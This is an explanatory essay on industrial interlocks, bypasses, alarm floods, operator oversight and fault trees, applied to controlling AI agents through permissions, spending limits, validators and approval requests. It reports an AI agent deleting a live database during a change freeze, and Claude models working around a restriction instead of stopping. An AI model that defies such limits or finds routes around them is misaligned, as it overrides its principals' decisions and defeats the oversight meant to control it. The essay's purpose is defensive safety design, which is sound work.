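The manual reset is necessary because someone may still be in the cell when the gate is shut. OSHA describes an accident in which a service worker cleaned the reflector of a light-beam sensor while the robot was in automatic mode. Once the reflector was clean, the sensor signalled that the robot could resume its program, and the robot struck the worker. The sensor worked correctly, but a manual reset would have kept the robot still until someone decided to restart it.

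The gate also has to be far enough from the arm. If the arm takes half a second to stop, a person walking in at 1.6 metres a second covers 80 centimetres before it stops. If worn brakes lengthen the stop to 0.8 seconds, the person covers 1.28 metres. A gate one metre from the arm's reach is then too close, even though its switch still works. OSHA therefore advises employers to recheck stopping performance and safety distances periodically. It also suggests monitoring the checksum of the safety settings, a number calculated from the settings that changes if anyone alters them.

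Sometimes a worker has to be inside the cell with the power on, for example to teach the robot a new path. The gate interlock would prevent this, so the worker switches to manual mode, which replaces the interlock with other protection. The robot moves at no more than 250 millimetres a second, and the worker carries the controls, including an enabling switch that stops the robot when the worker lets go.

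### A high-level trip on a tank

The trip on the petrol tank follows the same sequence, from float switch to logic unit to shutoff valve. The logic unit then keeps the valve shut, even if the level drops, until someone finds out why the tank overfilled and resets the trip by hand. Without this latch, the valve would reopen once lorries had drawn off a few centimetres of petrol, and the same fault would fill the tank to the rim again.

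Emergency buttons also need to latch. On 28 January 2009, dimethyl sulphate leaked at a French chemical plant, and a worker pressed the emergency stop. According to the French Ministry of Ecology, the press had no effect because the worker did not hold the button down for the system's full cycle of a tenth of a second. The plant replaced all its emergency buttons with ones that lock when pressed.

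The settings also have to be in the right order. An alarm should come before the trip, so that staff can act first, and the trip must leave enough time for the valve to close. On 11 August 2012, a ship unloading propane at a French site used two compressors instead of one to save time. The relief valves on one storage sphere opened at 10.9 bar and released propane. There was no earlier warning because the site had set the pressure alarm above that value. The site later set its two alarm levels to 10.4 and 10.7 bar.

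### Separate parts for control and protection

A French plant restarted its ammonia circuit without a pressure transmitter that served both control and protection, so it lost both at once. According to the French Ministry of Ecology, 24 people felt unwell, and four of them went to hospital as a precaution.

A transmitter shared by the controller and the trip is dangerous even when it is in place, because a single fault can both raise the pressure and delay the shutdown. Suppose the transmitter reads 2 bar too low. The controller holds the reading at 13 bar, which raises the true pressure to 15 bar. The trip is set at 14 bar, so it doesn't act until the true pressure reaches 16 bar. A trip with its own transmitter would have shut the circuit down at a true pressure of 14 bar.

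A similar accident happened on 26 April 2006 at a plant that handled sulphur dichloride. A faulty pressure sensor had caused the steam valve on a boiler to close. When staff disconnected the sensor for maintenance, the valve opened. The boiler heated from 24 to 120 °C in half an hour, and the leak that followed released hydrogen chloride into the building and cost €270,000 in lost production. The company later added a safety loop, independent of the normal control system, that prevents automatic restart after high pressure. The French Ministry of Ecology concludes that a process control system cannot count as a safety system.

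Control and safety systems with separate sensors can still fail together if they share other equipment. At the hydrogen peroxide plant that exploded in 1992, control and safety devices acted on the same equipment, according to BARPI, and the company later installed a shutdown system independent of the control system. In July 2010, a fire in an electrical cabinet at a French carbonate factory cut off all control for two hours. The factory had duplicated its power lines but ran all its control cables through a single tray. The gas scrubber stopped, the controls for the accidental pollution basin stopped working, and about 400 kilograms of fish died in the nearby river.

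The benefit of separation is harder to measure from accident counts. Control functions were involved in 80% of the processing accidents that the ministry studied and safety functions in 25%. The figures total more than 100% because some controllers did both jobs. The difference doesn't prove that safety systems are more reliable, since control systems work all day and safety systems only when something goes wrong.

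Separation also costs money, gives staff more equipment to test, and adds a new source of needless trips, which can cause damage themselves. It makes a joint failure less likely but does not rule one out.

### Buncefield

On the night of 10 December 2005, petrol was flowing from a pipeline into Tank 912 at the Buncefield oil depot, north of London. The tank could hold six million litres. The official account, the Competent Authority's *Buncefield*, comes from HSE and the Environment Agency, which regulate such sites jointly. At 3:05 in the morning, the reading on the control-room screen stopped rising, although the tank was still filling. The tank appeared to have several layers of protection:

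| Protection | What it depended on | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Level shown on the screen | The gauge | It froze at 3:05 |
| "User", "high" and "high-high" alarms | The same gauge | All three stayed silent |
| High-level switch with an alarm and automatic shutoff | Its own sensor | It was inoperable |

The three alarms added little protection against this fault because they all relied on the stuck gauge. Staff were used to waiting for the alarms before acting, so the lack of an alarm suggested that nothing was wrong. A rate check could have revealed the frozen reading more than two hours before the overflow.

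Petrol began to spill from the roof vents by 5:37. A white vapour cloud spread to about 360 metres across. People outside the depot and waiting lorry drivers raised the alarm. By 6:01, more than 250,000 litres had escaped, at over 10,000 litres a minute. Someone then pressed the fire alarm button, which started the firewater pump, and a spark from the pump probably ignited the cloud. The explosion injured more than 40 people but killed nobody, partly because it happened early on a Sunday. The fire engulfed more than 20 tanks and lasted five days.

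The high-level switch should have prevented the accident. A DNV GL presentation (2016) traces its signal through a computer to a command that closes the valve. The switch had its own sensor and a higher setting than the alarms. It was also fairly new; the site had installed it in July 2004.

The tank's original switch, from the early 1980s, had no built-in test. Its replacement had a test lever, which needed a padlock to hold it in the working position. The supplier, TAV Engineering, did not make this clear, and the installer, Motherwell Control Systems, apparently thought the padlock was only there to prevent tampering and left it off. After each periodic test, the lever was either left in the position that disabled the switch or could fall into it.

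So the proof test could leave the switch disabled. DNV GL gives the missing instruction and the reason for it: technicians must replace the padlock after a test because the lever could otherwise fall. Someone who knows the reason is less likely to treat the padlock as optional. A design that needs no padlock, such as a lever that springs back by itself, would be more robust.

The gauge and the switch were technically independent, but the same organisation looked after both. The gauge had been sticking intermittently since a service in August 2005, and neither the managers nor the contractors dealt with the problem effectively. The Competent Authority blames weak management and pressure to keep fuel moving, and found no new lessons in the accident about preventing major accidents. This supports HSE's older view that most such failures are foreseeable. Five companies were convicted and had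 to pay almost £10 million in fines and costs, according to HSE's *Buncefield response*. The Buncefield Major Incident Investigation Board's *Recommendations on the design and operation of fuel storage sites* gave priority to preventing liquid from escaping the tank, and called for high-integrity systems to do so.

The French refinery spill of 2009 was nearly the reverse, since the independent alarm there worked but could not close a valve.

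### Bypasses that outlast their reasons

Plants sometimes have to bypass an interlock, for example to repair a sensor or start a cold unit. The danger is that staff forget the bypass is in place or don't replace the protection it removes. In the French Ministry of Ecology's sensor study, bypasses account for 10% of the sensor malfunctions with a known cause in chemicals and pharmaceuticals, and 29% in food processing. Judging by the other percentages in the same table, these are probably three accidents out of 29 and two out of seven, which are too few for a meaningful comparison between the industries.

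At the Japanese refinery hit by the 2011 earthquake, a storage sphere full of test water fell on a pipe, and gas escaped. The shutoff valve had been bypassed and had to be closed by hand, which the pool of gas made impossible. Manual closing could work only if nothing was leaking near the valve, so it was no substitute for a valve meant to stop leaks. BARPI reports that most of the 17 spheres nearby collapsed and that five explosions followed, the largest with a fireball 600 metres across.

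A bypass can also cover more than its label suggests. In the French nitric acid accident of 2002, the bypass on the low-level alarm also covered the high-level alarm, because the two were linked. A list of active bypasses would probably have shown only the low-level alarm. Staff could have discovered the problem by sending test signals to the neighbouring alarms after setting the bypass, but few people would think to test an alarm they hadn't touched.

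Other bypasses led to accidents because the people who knew about them had left. At a French refinery in 2005, staff disabled a furnace's low-flow protection for three hours and did not tell the next shift. The furnace tubes had overheated and clogged with coke, and about a day later one broke and started a fire. In September 2000, a maintenance worker at a chemical plant bypassed all the safety devices on a heating circuit to restart production at night, planning to control the temperature by hand. The worker then left for half an hour to answer a call from another workshop, and the fluid passed 180 °C and burst a pipe joint.

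After its 2012 leak, the phosgene plant described earlier restricted the conditions for bypasses and defined who could set one. An expiry time would also help, because the protection would return unless someone renewed the bypass. The French Ministry of Ecology notes that operators often bypass automation because it gives false alarms or gets in the way of their work. But if managers respond only by restricting operators further, the operators may find more complicated and riskier workarounds. It is often better to fix the problem that led them to bypass the automation.

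### Limits outside the agent's control

An AI agent's interlocks are in the software around the model. The model proposes an action, and a separate program or server carries it out only if it meets a stated condition. Four kinds are common, shown here for an agent that handles refunds in an online shop:

| Interlock | Example | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow credentials: a password or digital key that opens only what the task needs | The agent's account can read orders but can't delete them | Misuse of the access it has |
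| List of permitted actions | The agent can send replies and issue refunds, and nothing else | A refund to the wrong customer |
| Spending limit | €50 per refund and €500 a day | Wrong refunds below the limit |
| Rate limit | 20 refunds an hour | Slow, steady damage |

These limits can stop errors whose cause nobody foresaw. In the earlier example of the interrupted migration, a limit of €50 per refund would have blocked the mistaken payment of €1,250 even if nobody had anticipated the mixture of euros and cents. It would not have blocked a refund of €40 for an item that cost 40 cents.

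The limits also depend on each other. With only the limits per refund and per hour, an agent stuck in a loop could pay out €24,000 a day. The daily limit reduces this to €500. If the shop runs ten copies of the agent and each has its own counter, they could pay out €5,000 a day, so the bank account should have a single counter that all the copies share.

As on the tank, the protection must not share parts with what it guards against. A list of permitted actions does little good if the agent can edit the file containing it. A spending limit should use the amount in the payment order itself, since the agent's description of the payment may be wrong. If the daily counter returns to zero at midnight, a faulty agent starts paying again even if no one has looked at the fault, much as the robot resumed when its reflector was clean. A safer design keeps refunds blocked until a person releases them.

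Permissions, like the bypass at the acid plant, can allow more than they appear to. In PostgreSQL, a widely used database, only a table's owner or an administrator can change the table's structure. The owner can also delete the table, so a developer who makes the agent's account the owner to let it add a column also lets it delete everything in the table.

Robots need a more elaborate interlock, because the danger of a movement depends on speed and position. Engineers can pair the learned controller with a much simpler one whose behaviour they have verified, and add a monitor that switches to the simple controller in time. Computer scientists call this a Simplex architecture. Suppose a learned model steers a warehouse robot at up to two metres a second, and the simple controller can only brake, at one metre per second every second. The robot then needs this much room:

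stopping distance = speed² ÷ (2 × braking rate) = 2² ÷ (2 × 1) = 2 metres

If the monitor checks the distance ten times a second, the robot can travel another 20 centimetres between checks. The monitor therefore has to start the braking when an obstacle is 2.2 metres away. If it waits until one metre, the simple controller takes over too late.

This design is attractive because engineers have to verify only the distance sensor, the monitor and the brakes, not the learned model, which may be impossible to verify. But their calculation holds only under its assumptions. On a wet floor that halves the braking rate, the robot needs four metres to stop. And if the monitor uses the same camera software as the learned model, neither will detect an obstacle that the software misses.

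### The Replit deletion

In July 2025, an AI agent deleted Jason Lemkin's live database during a freeze on changes. The freeze was an instruction in the text the model received. Nothing in the database enforced it, so the database carried out the deletion like any other command.

An instruction makes a forbidden action less likely, often much less, but an agent can still disregard it. Suppose an agent respects a freeze on database changes on 99 of every 100 occasions when it might break it. Over 100 such occasions, the chance of at least one breach is 63%, if the occasions are independent. With an interlock that has no gaps, the database rejects the forbidden command every time the agent tries it.

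A freeze is easy to turn into an interlock because software can check whether one is in effect. Developers can make the agent's account read-only during the freeze. The separate development databases that Replit promised would also help, because the same mistaken command would destroy only a test copy. Replit also announced work on a mode in which the agent can only plan and chat. That mode is an interlock only if the software gives the agent no tool for changing anything, rather than just instructing it not to make changes.

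These barriers make the agent less useful. An agent without access to the live database can't repair a fault there at night, and somebody has to transfer its finished work. Users may disable the barriers, as plant operators do. Many coding agents ask for approval before they run a command, and many also have a setting that turns these requests off. Someone who has approved fifty harmless commands in an hour might understandably use it. Users are less likely to disable narrow credentials, which don't interrupt anyone as long as the agent stays within its task.

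### A validator between proposal and execution

A chemical plant can similarly separate a model from its actuators. *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026) addresses faults for which conventional control has no response. When these occur, plants rely on operators to read alarms, drawings and procedures and work out how to reach a safe condition without a full shutdown. In the tutorial's design, a language model does part of this work but is not allowed to operate any equipment.

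When the plant's diagnostic system detects a fault, software collects the current state of the plant and looks up relevant facts in a knowledge graph (a database of components, connections and operating limits). The model uses this information to propose an action in a fixed format, such as a new operating mode or a lower flow. A validator outside the model checks the proposal. If the validator accepts it, the conventional controls carry it out. If not, the model receives the reason and tries again. After a set number of failed attempts, a fallback designed by engineers takes over.

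The tutorial describes two kinds of validator. One, a symbolic validator, checks the proposal against rules, for example whether the named valve exists and whether the plant can reach the proposed mode from its present one. This suits the tutorial's first test environment, a simulated mixing unit with three tanks that normally empty through a main pump. If that pump fails, the right response is to switch to the bypass pump. If only a sensor has failed, the main pump still works, and switching would be an over-reaction.

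The other kind runs a simulation of the plant, called a digital twin, to see what the action would do. The second environment, a simulated reactor that produces heat, shows why this can be necessary. As deposits build up on the cooling surfaces, the cooling valve opens further until it is fully open. The model can then propose a lower temperature that breaks no rule but that the plant can't reach. A simulation would show this, and the model could propose reducing the inflow instead. Simulations take longer, so there is time for fewer attempts.

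The tutorial describes a design but reports no performance figures to show that it works. One weakness is that, in its equations, the validator receives the same plant state and knowledge graph as the model. If the graph omits a pipe connection, the model may propose a dangerous route and the validator may approve it. A sensor that reads too low gives both the same wrong reading, which is the same problem as with the shared ammonia transmitter. A digital twin also may not simulate a fault that nobody expected.

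Vyas and colleagues address some of this. They want people to review the safety-critical parts of the knowledge graph, and for slow actions they add monitoring that compares the plant's actual behaviour with the prediction. The plant's existing interlocks and safety instrumented systems also stay in place. This is probably the most important measure, because a wrong approval then doesn't remove the final protection. The validator is better seen as part of normal control than as a replacement for the trip.

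The number of attempts affects safety as well as resource use. The tutorial notes that symbolic checks use very few resources, so a plant can allow many of them. But if a model keeps making different unsafe proposals and the validator misses one in fifty, the chance that at least one gets through is 2% after one attempt and about 18% after ten. Explaining each rejection helps the model find a good answer, but it could also lead the model towards a bad answer that the validator doesn't recognise.

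The paper describes cases where the framework is the wrong choice. If a lookup table can supply the right response, or the plant's faults are few and well known, ordinary programmed logic is enough. If the plant has to react within milliseconds, a language model is too slow.

### Conditions that software can't check

Every interlock needs a condition that a device can test, and this is often only a substitute for the condition that matters. A robot cell's gate switch detects whether the gate is shut, but the designers care whether anyone is inside, so someone must also check that the cell is empty before pressing the reset button. Such substitutes tend to work well in factories because the hazards are physical and stay in known places.

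Many of the harms an agent can do depend on meaning. A database can test whether a command would delete a live table, but a mail server can't test whether an email would mislead a customer. Two emails to the same person can differ by a single "not", and the server handles both the same way. Similarly, a €40 refund may be right or wrong depending on what the customer wrote and what happened to the parcel.

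Developers can have a second model read an agent's email before it goes out. This may catch many errors, but the second model also makes mistakes, some of which will be the same as the first model's. Because the check will stop a bad email only some of the time, developers have to measure how often it succeeds, as they would for a fault detector. It cannot replace a hard limit where one is possible.

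An agent may also reach the forbidden result by another route. Unlike a valve, a person may look for a way around an interlock. At a French power station in July 2009, an operator overrode the high and very high levels on the daily fuel tanks to keep a transfer going, and about 22 cubic metres of fuel oil overflowed. A capable agent with a task to finish can behave more like that operator than like a valve. In Anthropic's report of October 2026, Claude models mostly worked around a restriction instead of stopping, which suggests that this is a practical concern. An agent doesn't need hostile intent to do this, since it may treat a refused command as an obstacle to its task.

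Developers do better to guard against harmful outcomes than to forbid particular commands. A list of forbidden commands doesn't stop a harmful command that nobody thought to include. A list of permitted commands is safer, but permitted commands can still cause harm in combination. Backups in a separate account, for example, survive whatever command the agent uses to delete the original data, as long as it has no credentials for that account.

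Confidential information is harder to protect with an interlock. An agent that can read customer records and send emails can disclose the records using two permitted actions. Developers could have software block all outgoing emails once the agent has opened a record, which is easy to check, but then the agent couldn't answer a customer who asks about an order.

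## Human operators as the last safeguard

When software can't test the condition that matters, such as whether an email is misleading or a refund is wrong, designers usually rely on a person. For decades, industrial plants have relied on control-room operators to watch the automation, respond to alarms that trigger no automatic action, and take over when the automation fails. Developers who approve an AI agent's commands or watch it work have a similar job.

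### Errors in French control rooms

In the French Ministry of Ecology's study of processing failures, the direct cause of 173 of 275 accidents (63%) was a monitoring error, meaning that someone supervising the process remotely missed, misread or mishandled information about it. Component failures caused the other 102, although one passage in the study lists them as the leading direct cause. In 70% of the monitoring errors, the operator reacted late or not at all.

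In about half of the monitoring errors, the information never reached the operator or the operator didn't notice it. In more than a quarter, the operator had the information but misunderstood it. The rest were wrong decisions and slips in carrying out correct ones.

In nearly 80% of these "perception error" cases, the operator had no access to the measurement they needed, either because nobody had planned to display it or because the equipment that should have supplied it was out of order. A more attentive operator would therefore probably have made little difference in about 69 accidents (173 × 0.5 × 0.8), a quarter of all 275. In January 2004, for example, water containing zinc leaked at a French metal plant, and a pumping error sent it untreated into a canal for three days, releasing 700 kilograms of zinc. The control room couldn't detect the discharge because the leak detection system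 and the data link to the central computer had both failed.

Operators who misunderstand alarms can let an accident continue, as happened on 27 March 1998. At 4:50 that morning, a disc broke in the liquid ammonia circuit of a urea workshop, and ammonia drifted from a 100-metre stack towards a city. Several alarms went off, but the operators misinterpreted them, and staff did not isolate the equipment until 6:25. By then, ten tonnes had escaped. The ministry blames inadequate information in the control room, poor diagnosis and poor training.

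### Alarm floods

Operators can also receive too much information. Shortly before an explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, on 24 July 1994, the two control-room operators received 275 unprioritized alarms in 11 minutes. According to the Health and Safety Executive's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, the number of alarms made their response less effective. The control system also indicated that a shut control valve was open, and the screens gave no overview of the process. Fewer alarms would have given the operators more time to find the shut valve, but they would still have had to doubt the signal that it was open.

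Alarm floods like this happen because designers add alarms one at a time. Alarms for low flow, low pressure and high level each make sense alone, but a single stopped pump can set off all three within seconds. Operators therefore get the most alarms when they have little time to read them.

EEMUA 191, a British industry guide, recommends an average of one or two alarms every ten minutes and fewer than ten at the peak. The ministry compares this with measurements from North American control rooms:

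| Alarms at a control station | Oil | Chemicals | Energy | EEMUA 191 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average per day | 1,200 | 1,500 | 2,000 | 150–300 |
| Average per ten minutes | 8 | 9 | 8 | 1–2 |
| Most in any ten minutes | 220 | 180 | 350 | Under 10 |

The energy figures are inconsistent (2,000 alarms a day is about 14 every ten minutes), but all three industries are far above the guideline.

False alarms can hide a real one even when operators face fewer alarms than at Milford Haven. On 28 May 2011, a French refinery was replacing the level sensors on its fuel tanks, and the new ones gave many false alarms on cold nights. Staff mistakenly scheduled a full tank for filling at 1:30 a.m. Its very-high-level alarm worked, but the operator couldn't pick it out among the false ones from neighbouring tanks. An employee on a round found the tank overflowing at about 5 a.m., and 1,000 cubic metres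 of fuel oil spilled into the retention basin.

### Trusting the scale

At the French site that released zirconium tetrachloride in 2007, staff trusted the tank's scale over repeated pressure alarms, although other instruments also contradicted the scale. At 12:50 a.m., the pressure in the tank rose above its alarm threshold and stayed there, a sign that the protective disc had burst. One minute later, the hydrogen chloride level in the building passed the detectors' threshold of five parts per million. Staff did not stop the second of the two machines feeding the tank until 1:50 a.m. The accident injured three employees.

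The gas detectors should have convinced the operators that the scale was wrong, because it showed free space in the tank, which doesn't explain gas in the building. But operators often have good reason to trust an instrument that has seemed reliable for years. In a 1997 experiment that the ministry cites, operators detected only 40% of an automated system's faults when its reliability was constant, compared with 70% when its performance was erratic.

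Most of the wrong decisions in the French accidents involved distrust of the automation instead. For example, operators ignored alarms that arrived in waves during a start-up. General advice to trust the automation either more or less would therefore prevent some accidents and cause others. Operators need a way to test a particular reading, such as comparing the scale's reading with the amount delivered to the tank.

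### Bainbridge's argument

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) why better automation can make the operator's job harder. Designers automate the tasks they know how to specify, which leaves the operator with the rare and difficult ones. The operator first has to notice that something is wrong, but people can't stay attentive for more than about half an hour to a display on which little happens. The operator then has to work out the state of the process and control it by hand, but automation has taken away the practice that both skills need.

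Bainbridge pointed out that many operators at the time still had skills from years of manual control, which later generations would lack. The most reliable systems might therefore need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice.

In October 2002, oil in a turbine generator at a French power station overheated unnoticed for about 12 hours after a restart, then caught fire. Before the station automated its start-ups, field operators spent several days after each one checking temperatures and filters and listening for vibrations. By the time of the fire, they had gradually given up these rounds. Few plants made up for the lost practice with training. Of 107 British sites in a 2002 survey, 23% had a specific programme to train control-room operators in control procedures and emergencies, and 3% had a simulator.

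Some programmers who use AI agents describe a similar loss of practice. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, interviewed 12 regular users of AI, one of whom said that generating all their code had made their coding skills rusty. They then gave 36 people programming tasks to do with a coding agent. Sometimes the agent's code was correct, sometimes it failed visibly, and sometimes it had a silent defect that passed the automatic checks. Participants readily identified the visible failures but often missed the silent defects, even when confident. Some ran only general checks that could not have exposed these defects.

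These people had much the same weakness as the agents in Kraishan's trials, which noticed loud faults far more often than silent ones. A person is therefore a less independent check on an agent than it might seem. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, 2026) found that some developers treat passing tests as a guarantee that the code is correct, even though silent defects pass those tests.

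### Approving an agent's commands

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of the company's coding agent, Claude Code, approve 97% of its requests for permission to run a command. That figure alone doesn't show that users are careless, because most of the commands are probably harmless.

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study to find out whether people read approval requests, and did not tell them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one request showed a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if approved. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

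The testers were working in a test environment, not on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a developer with a live database. Anthropic also published the result to support replacing most requests with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The rate for developers at work may well be higher than 13.6%, but even at three times that rate, most of the dangerous commands would still get through.

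Developers who review code carefully do not always review an agent's actions carefully before approving them. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. Some of these actions may have been harmless, such as opening an ordinary file. But reading the finished code won't reveal that the agent deleted data or opened a file of passwords. Developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices approved actions without close review more often than others did, so awareness of the danger is apparently not enough, though these developers may also have been heavier users of agents.

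One practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) often approved an agent's requests without much thought because they were rushing to deliver. Another felt that following an agent too closely defeats the purpose of having one.

Approval requests are often hard to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging users' files, and the user's review played a part in 105 of them. In 80 reports, the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the request was uninformative because it showed the command but not its effect on the files. For example, a request to run "setup.py" looks routine, but the script can contain anything.

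This resembles the missing measurements in French control rooms. In both cases, the person is present and may be attentive but lacks the fact that would change the decision. The proportions are not comparable, though, because the French figure covers only perception errors, and people who lose files are more likely to write a report than people who lose nothing.

### Approval requests as alarms

The alarm guideline gives a rough idea of how many requests one person can handle. Anthropic estimates that approval requests ask developers for dozens or hundreds of decisions a day. Users spend an average of 20 hours a week with Claude Code, according to Anthropic. Over five working days, that is four hours a day, or 24 periods of ten minutes. For a developer who gets 100 requests a day:

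100 requests ÷ 24 periods = about 4.2 requests per ten minutes

A single agent's requests come to two to four times the recommended average for alarms. Three such agents running at once would send 12.5 requests every ten minutes, which exceeds even the guideline's peak limit. To stay within the recommended average, all three could send a combined total of only 24 to 48 requests in four hours.

Running the agent in a sandbox, a closed-off environment where it can execute commands without asking, can reduce the number of approval requests. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's figure that sandboxing cut Claude Code's requests by 84%. In the example, each agent would then send about 0.7 requests every ten minutes, and three agents would send two, just within the guideline. Nobody reviews what happens inside the sandbox, so it has to be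 set up correctly.

An industrial process continues while the operator thinks about an alarm, but an agent waits for an answer to its approval request. A single agent therefore can't flood a developer with requests the way alarms flooded the operators at the Milford Haven refinery. Approving a harmless command may also take only two seconds. But approval requests are usually harmless, whereas an alarm usually means that something is wrong. A developer who sees a hundred harmless requests for every dangerous one has little reason to expect the next to be dangerous.

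There is no established figure for how many agents one person can follow. Research on remote-controlled robots offers an upper limit, which Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich called fan-out:

fan-out = (time the agent works alone + time it needs from the person) ÷ time it needs from the person

Claude Code typically works for about 45 seconds before it stops, according to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). If the user needs 15 seconds to read the result and reply, the fan-out, or number of agents one person can supervise, is (45 + 15) ÷ 15 = 4. If the user takes a minute to check the work, the fan-out is (45 + 60) ÷ 60 = 1.75, which doesn't leave enough time for a second agent. Longer tasks help only if checking them doesn't take proportionally longer. If an agent works for 45 minutes and needs 15 minutes of review, the fan-out is still four. The real number is lower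 because agents sometimes need attention at the same moment and people lose time when they switch between tasks.

### How supervision changes with experience

More experienced Claude Code users approve fewer actions individually. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with 750 sessions do so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns, compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.

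Anthropic sees the higher interruption rate among experienced users as a change of method, in which they stop checking every step and intervene when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but the higher rate doesn't prove closer attention, because a user who approves each command can reject a bad one and has less need to interrupt. The most common reason for interrupting, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction, which is closer to steering the agent than to preventing harm.

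A user can interrupt an agent that spends several minutes on the wrong approach, but can't react in time to a command that deletes a table in less than a second. The user also has to be watching, and one of the people Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed scrolled through YouTube while the agent worked.

### Accidents that operators prevent

Accident records make operators look worse than they are. Suppose operators face 10,000 disturbances and handle 99% of them correctly. An accident database will contain 100 accidents with a monitoring error and none of the 9,900 successes.

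The French study contains indirect evidence of these successes. Slips in carrying out a decision, such as typing a wrong value, are the rarest kind of monitoring error in the sample. Yet the ministry estimates that they make up 70% to 80% of all human errors, and attributes the difference to staff correcting most of them in time. In July 2007, nobody caught the slip of a refinery operator who wanted to lower a valve's opening from 20% to 19.5% and entered a value below 10%. The unit shut down, and the refinery flared hydrocarbons for six hours. Operators there now change the setting with arrow keys, in steps of no more than one percentage point.

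Operators also limit accidents that the automation has failed to stop, and they can do so even when nobody has listed the fault beforehand. When the relief valves opened at the French propane site whose pressure alarm was set too high, the pump operator stopped the transfer and connected the two storage spheres, which lowered the pressure from 10.9 to 9.8 bar. At the cosmetics plant whose gas detection system ignored an off-scale signal, an operator noticed the leak.

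In Anthropic's experiment, the automated check blocked 800 dangerous commands that the testers allowed, but missed six that they caught. Replacing the testers with the check would have prevented far more harm overall. Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to live systems.

People seem to review more critically when an agent asks them less often and about something more meaningful. Claude Code users rejected 39% of plans, compared with 3% of requests for single actions. Many of those rejections were probably about preferences rather than danger, but a user who rejects a plan has usually read at least part of it. Fewer requests also seem to help, since the testers caught dangerous commands more than three times as often early in a session as after 50 requests. But even early on, they missed about five out of six, so asking less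 often is not enough.

One option is to ask for approval only when an action can't be undone and leave the rest to barriers that work without a person. In a sample of nearly a million agent actions on Anthropic's public API, only 0.8% appeared irreversible, as judged by a Claude model. At that rate, a developer whose agent takes 1,000 actions a day would get about eight requests, well within the alarm guideline. Each request could also state the action's effect, for example that a script will delete 1,240 files outside the project folder. To predict this, the software would have to run the script on a copy of the files, which takes time, and it couldn't test a payment or an email this way.

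## Fault trees and failures with a shared cause

A tank protected by a controller, an automatic trip and an operator overflows only if all three fail. To estimate how likely that is, engineers draw a fault tree. The tree starts from the accident (the top event) and works back to basic events, such as a stuck valve, for which engineers have failure data. Bell Laboratories developed the method in the early 1960s for the Minuteman missile.

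### A fault tree for the petrol tank

Without the operator, a small tree for the tank looks like this. The numbers are made-up probabilities that a part fails during one filling.

- Petrol overflows the tank (AND gate)
  - The controller does not stop the filling (OR gate)
    - The level gauge reads too low: 0.01
    - The control valve stays open: 0.005
  - The safety system does not stop the filling (OR gate)
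    - The high-level switch does not respond: 0.01
    - The shutoff valve stays open: 0.005

The event above an AND gate happens only if everything below the gate happens. With an OR gate, one of the events below is enough. If the events are independent, the probabilities follow two rules:

AND: P(A) × P(B)

OR: 1 − (1 − P(A)) × (1 − P(B)), or roughly P(A) + P(B) when both are small

Each OR gate comes to about 0.015. The AND gate multiplies the two, which gives 0.000225, or one overflow in about 4,400 fillings.

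The tree also shows the minimal cut sets. A cut set is a group of basic events that together cause the accident, and it is minimal if leaving out any one of them would prevent the accident. This tree has four, each with one failure on the controller's side and one on the safety system's side. The most likely is a faulty gauge with a faulty switch, which has a probability of 0.0001. This combination occurred at Buncefield.

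Suppose the depot saves money by having the controller and the safety system close the same valve. Multiplying gate by gate still gives 0.000225, which is wrong because it counts the one valve twice. The valve can now cause an overflow by failing alone, and the only other minimal cut set is the gauge and the switch failing together. The true probability is about 0.005 + 0.0001 = 0.0051, or one overflow in about 200 fillings.

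### Two probes in the same water

A drawing shows a valve that two devices share, but not the dirt, bad batch of parts or careless technician that could also disable both. Engineers often represent these hidden causes together with one number, the share of a device's failures that would also affect its duplicate.

Take two level probes that each fail with probability 0.01. If they are independent, both fail with probability 0.0001. If 10% of their failures are shared, the calculation changes:

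shared failures: 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001

separate failures of both: (0.9 × 0.01)² = 0.000081

total: about 0.0011

That is eleven times the figure for independent probes. Adding a third probe of the same kind would only reduce it to 0.0010, whereas three independent probes would fail together with probability 0.000001. Cutting the shared portion to 2% would help more, because two probes would then fail together with probability 0.0003. The shared portion is usually the least certain number in the calculation. Joint failures are rare, so engineers often estimate it from a checklist of how well the parts are separated.

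Two probes failed together at a French plastics plant on 22 July 2000. The plant cooled its reactors with water from a cooling tower basin. When the level dropped, a "low" probe was supposed to open a valve to refill the basin. If the level kept dropping, a "very low" probe was supposed to raise an alarm in the control room and block the start of a new batch. According to ARIA, both probes were vibrating blades, and both were fouled with dirt. The valve didn't open, no alarm sounded, and a batch of styrene and acrylonitrile passed the pre-start checks and went ahead.

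At 10:40 pm, an operator noticed that a 75-cubic-metre reactor had reached 125 °C. The control system was calling for cooling, but the basin was almost out of water and staff could not restart the pumps. They added three loads of cold water, but each lowered the temperature by only 0.7 °C, and then the reactor had no room for more. They finally added a chemical to stop the reaction and emptied all 65 tonnes into a tank below. By then the reactor was at 140 °C and had reached the limits of the process.

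A single ordinary problem was enough to make both probes fail, although a fault tree would put them under an AND gate, as if two separate things had to go wrong. Fouling, clogging and jamming caused 34% of the sensor malfunctions with a known cause (probably ten out of 29) in the chemical and pharmaceutical accidents that the French Ministry of Ecology studied.

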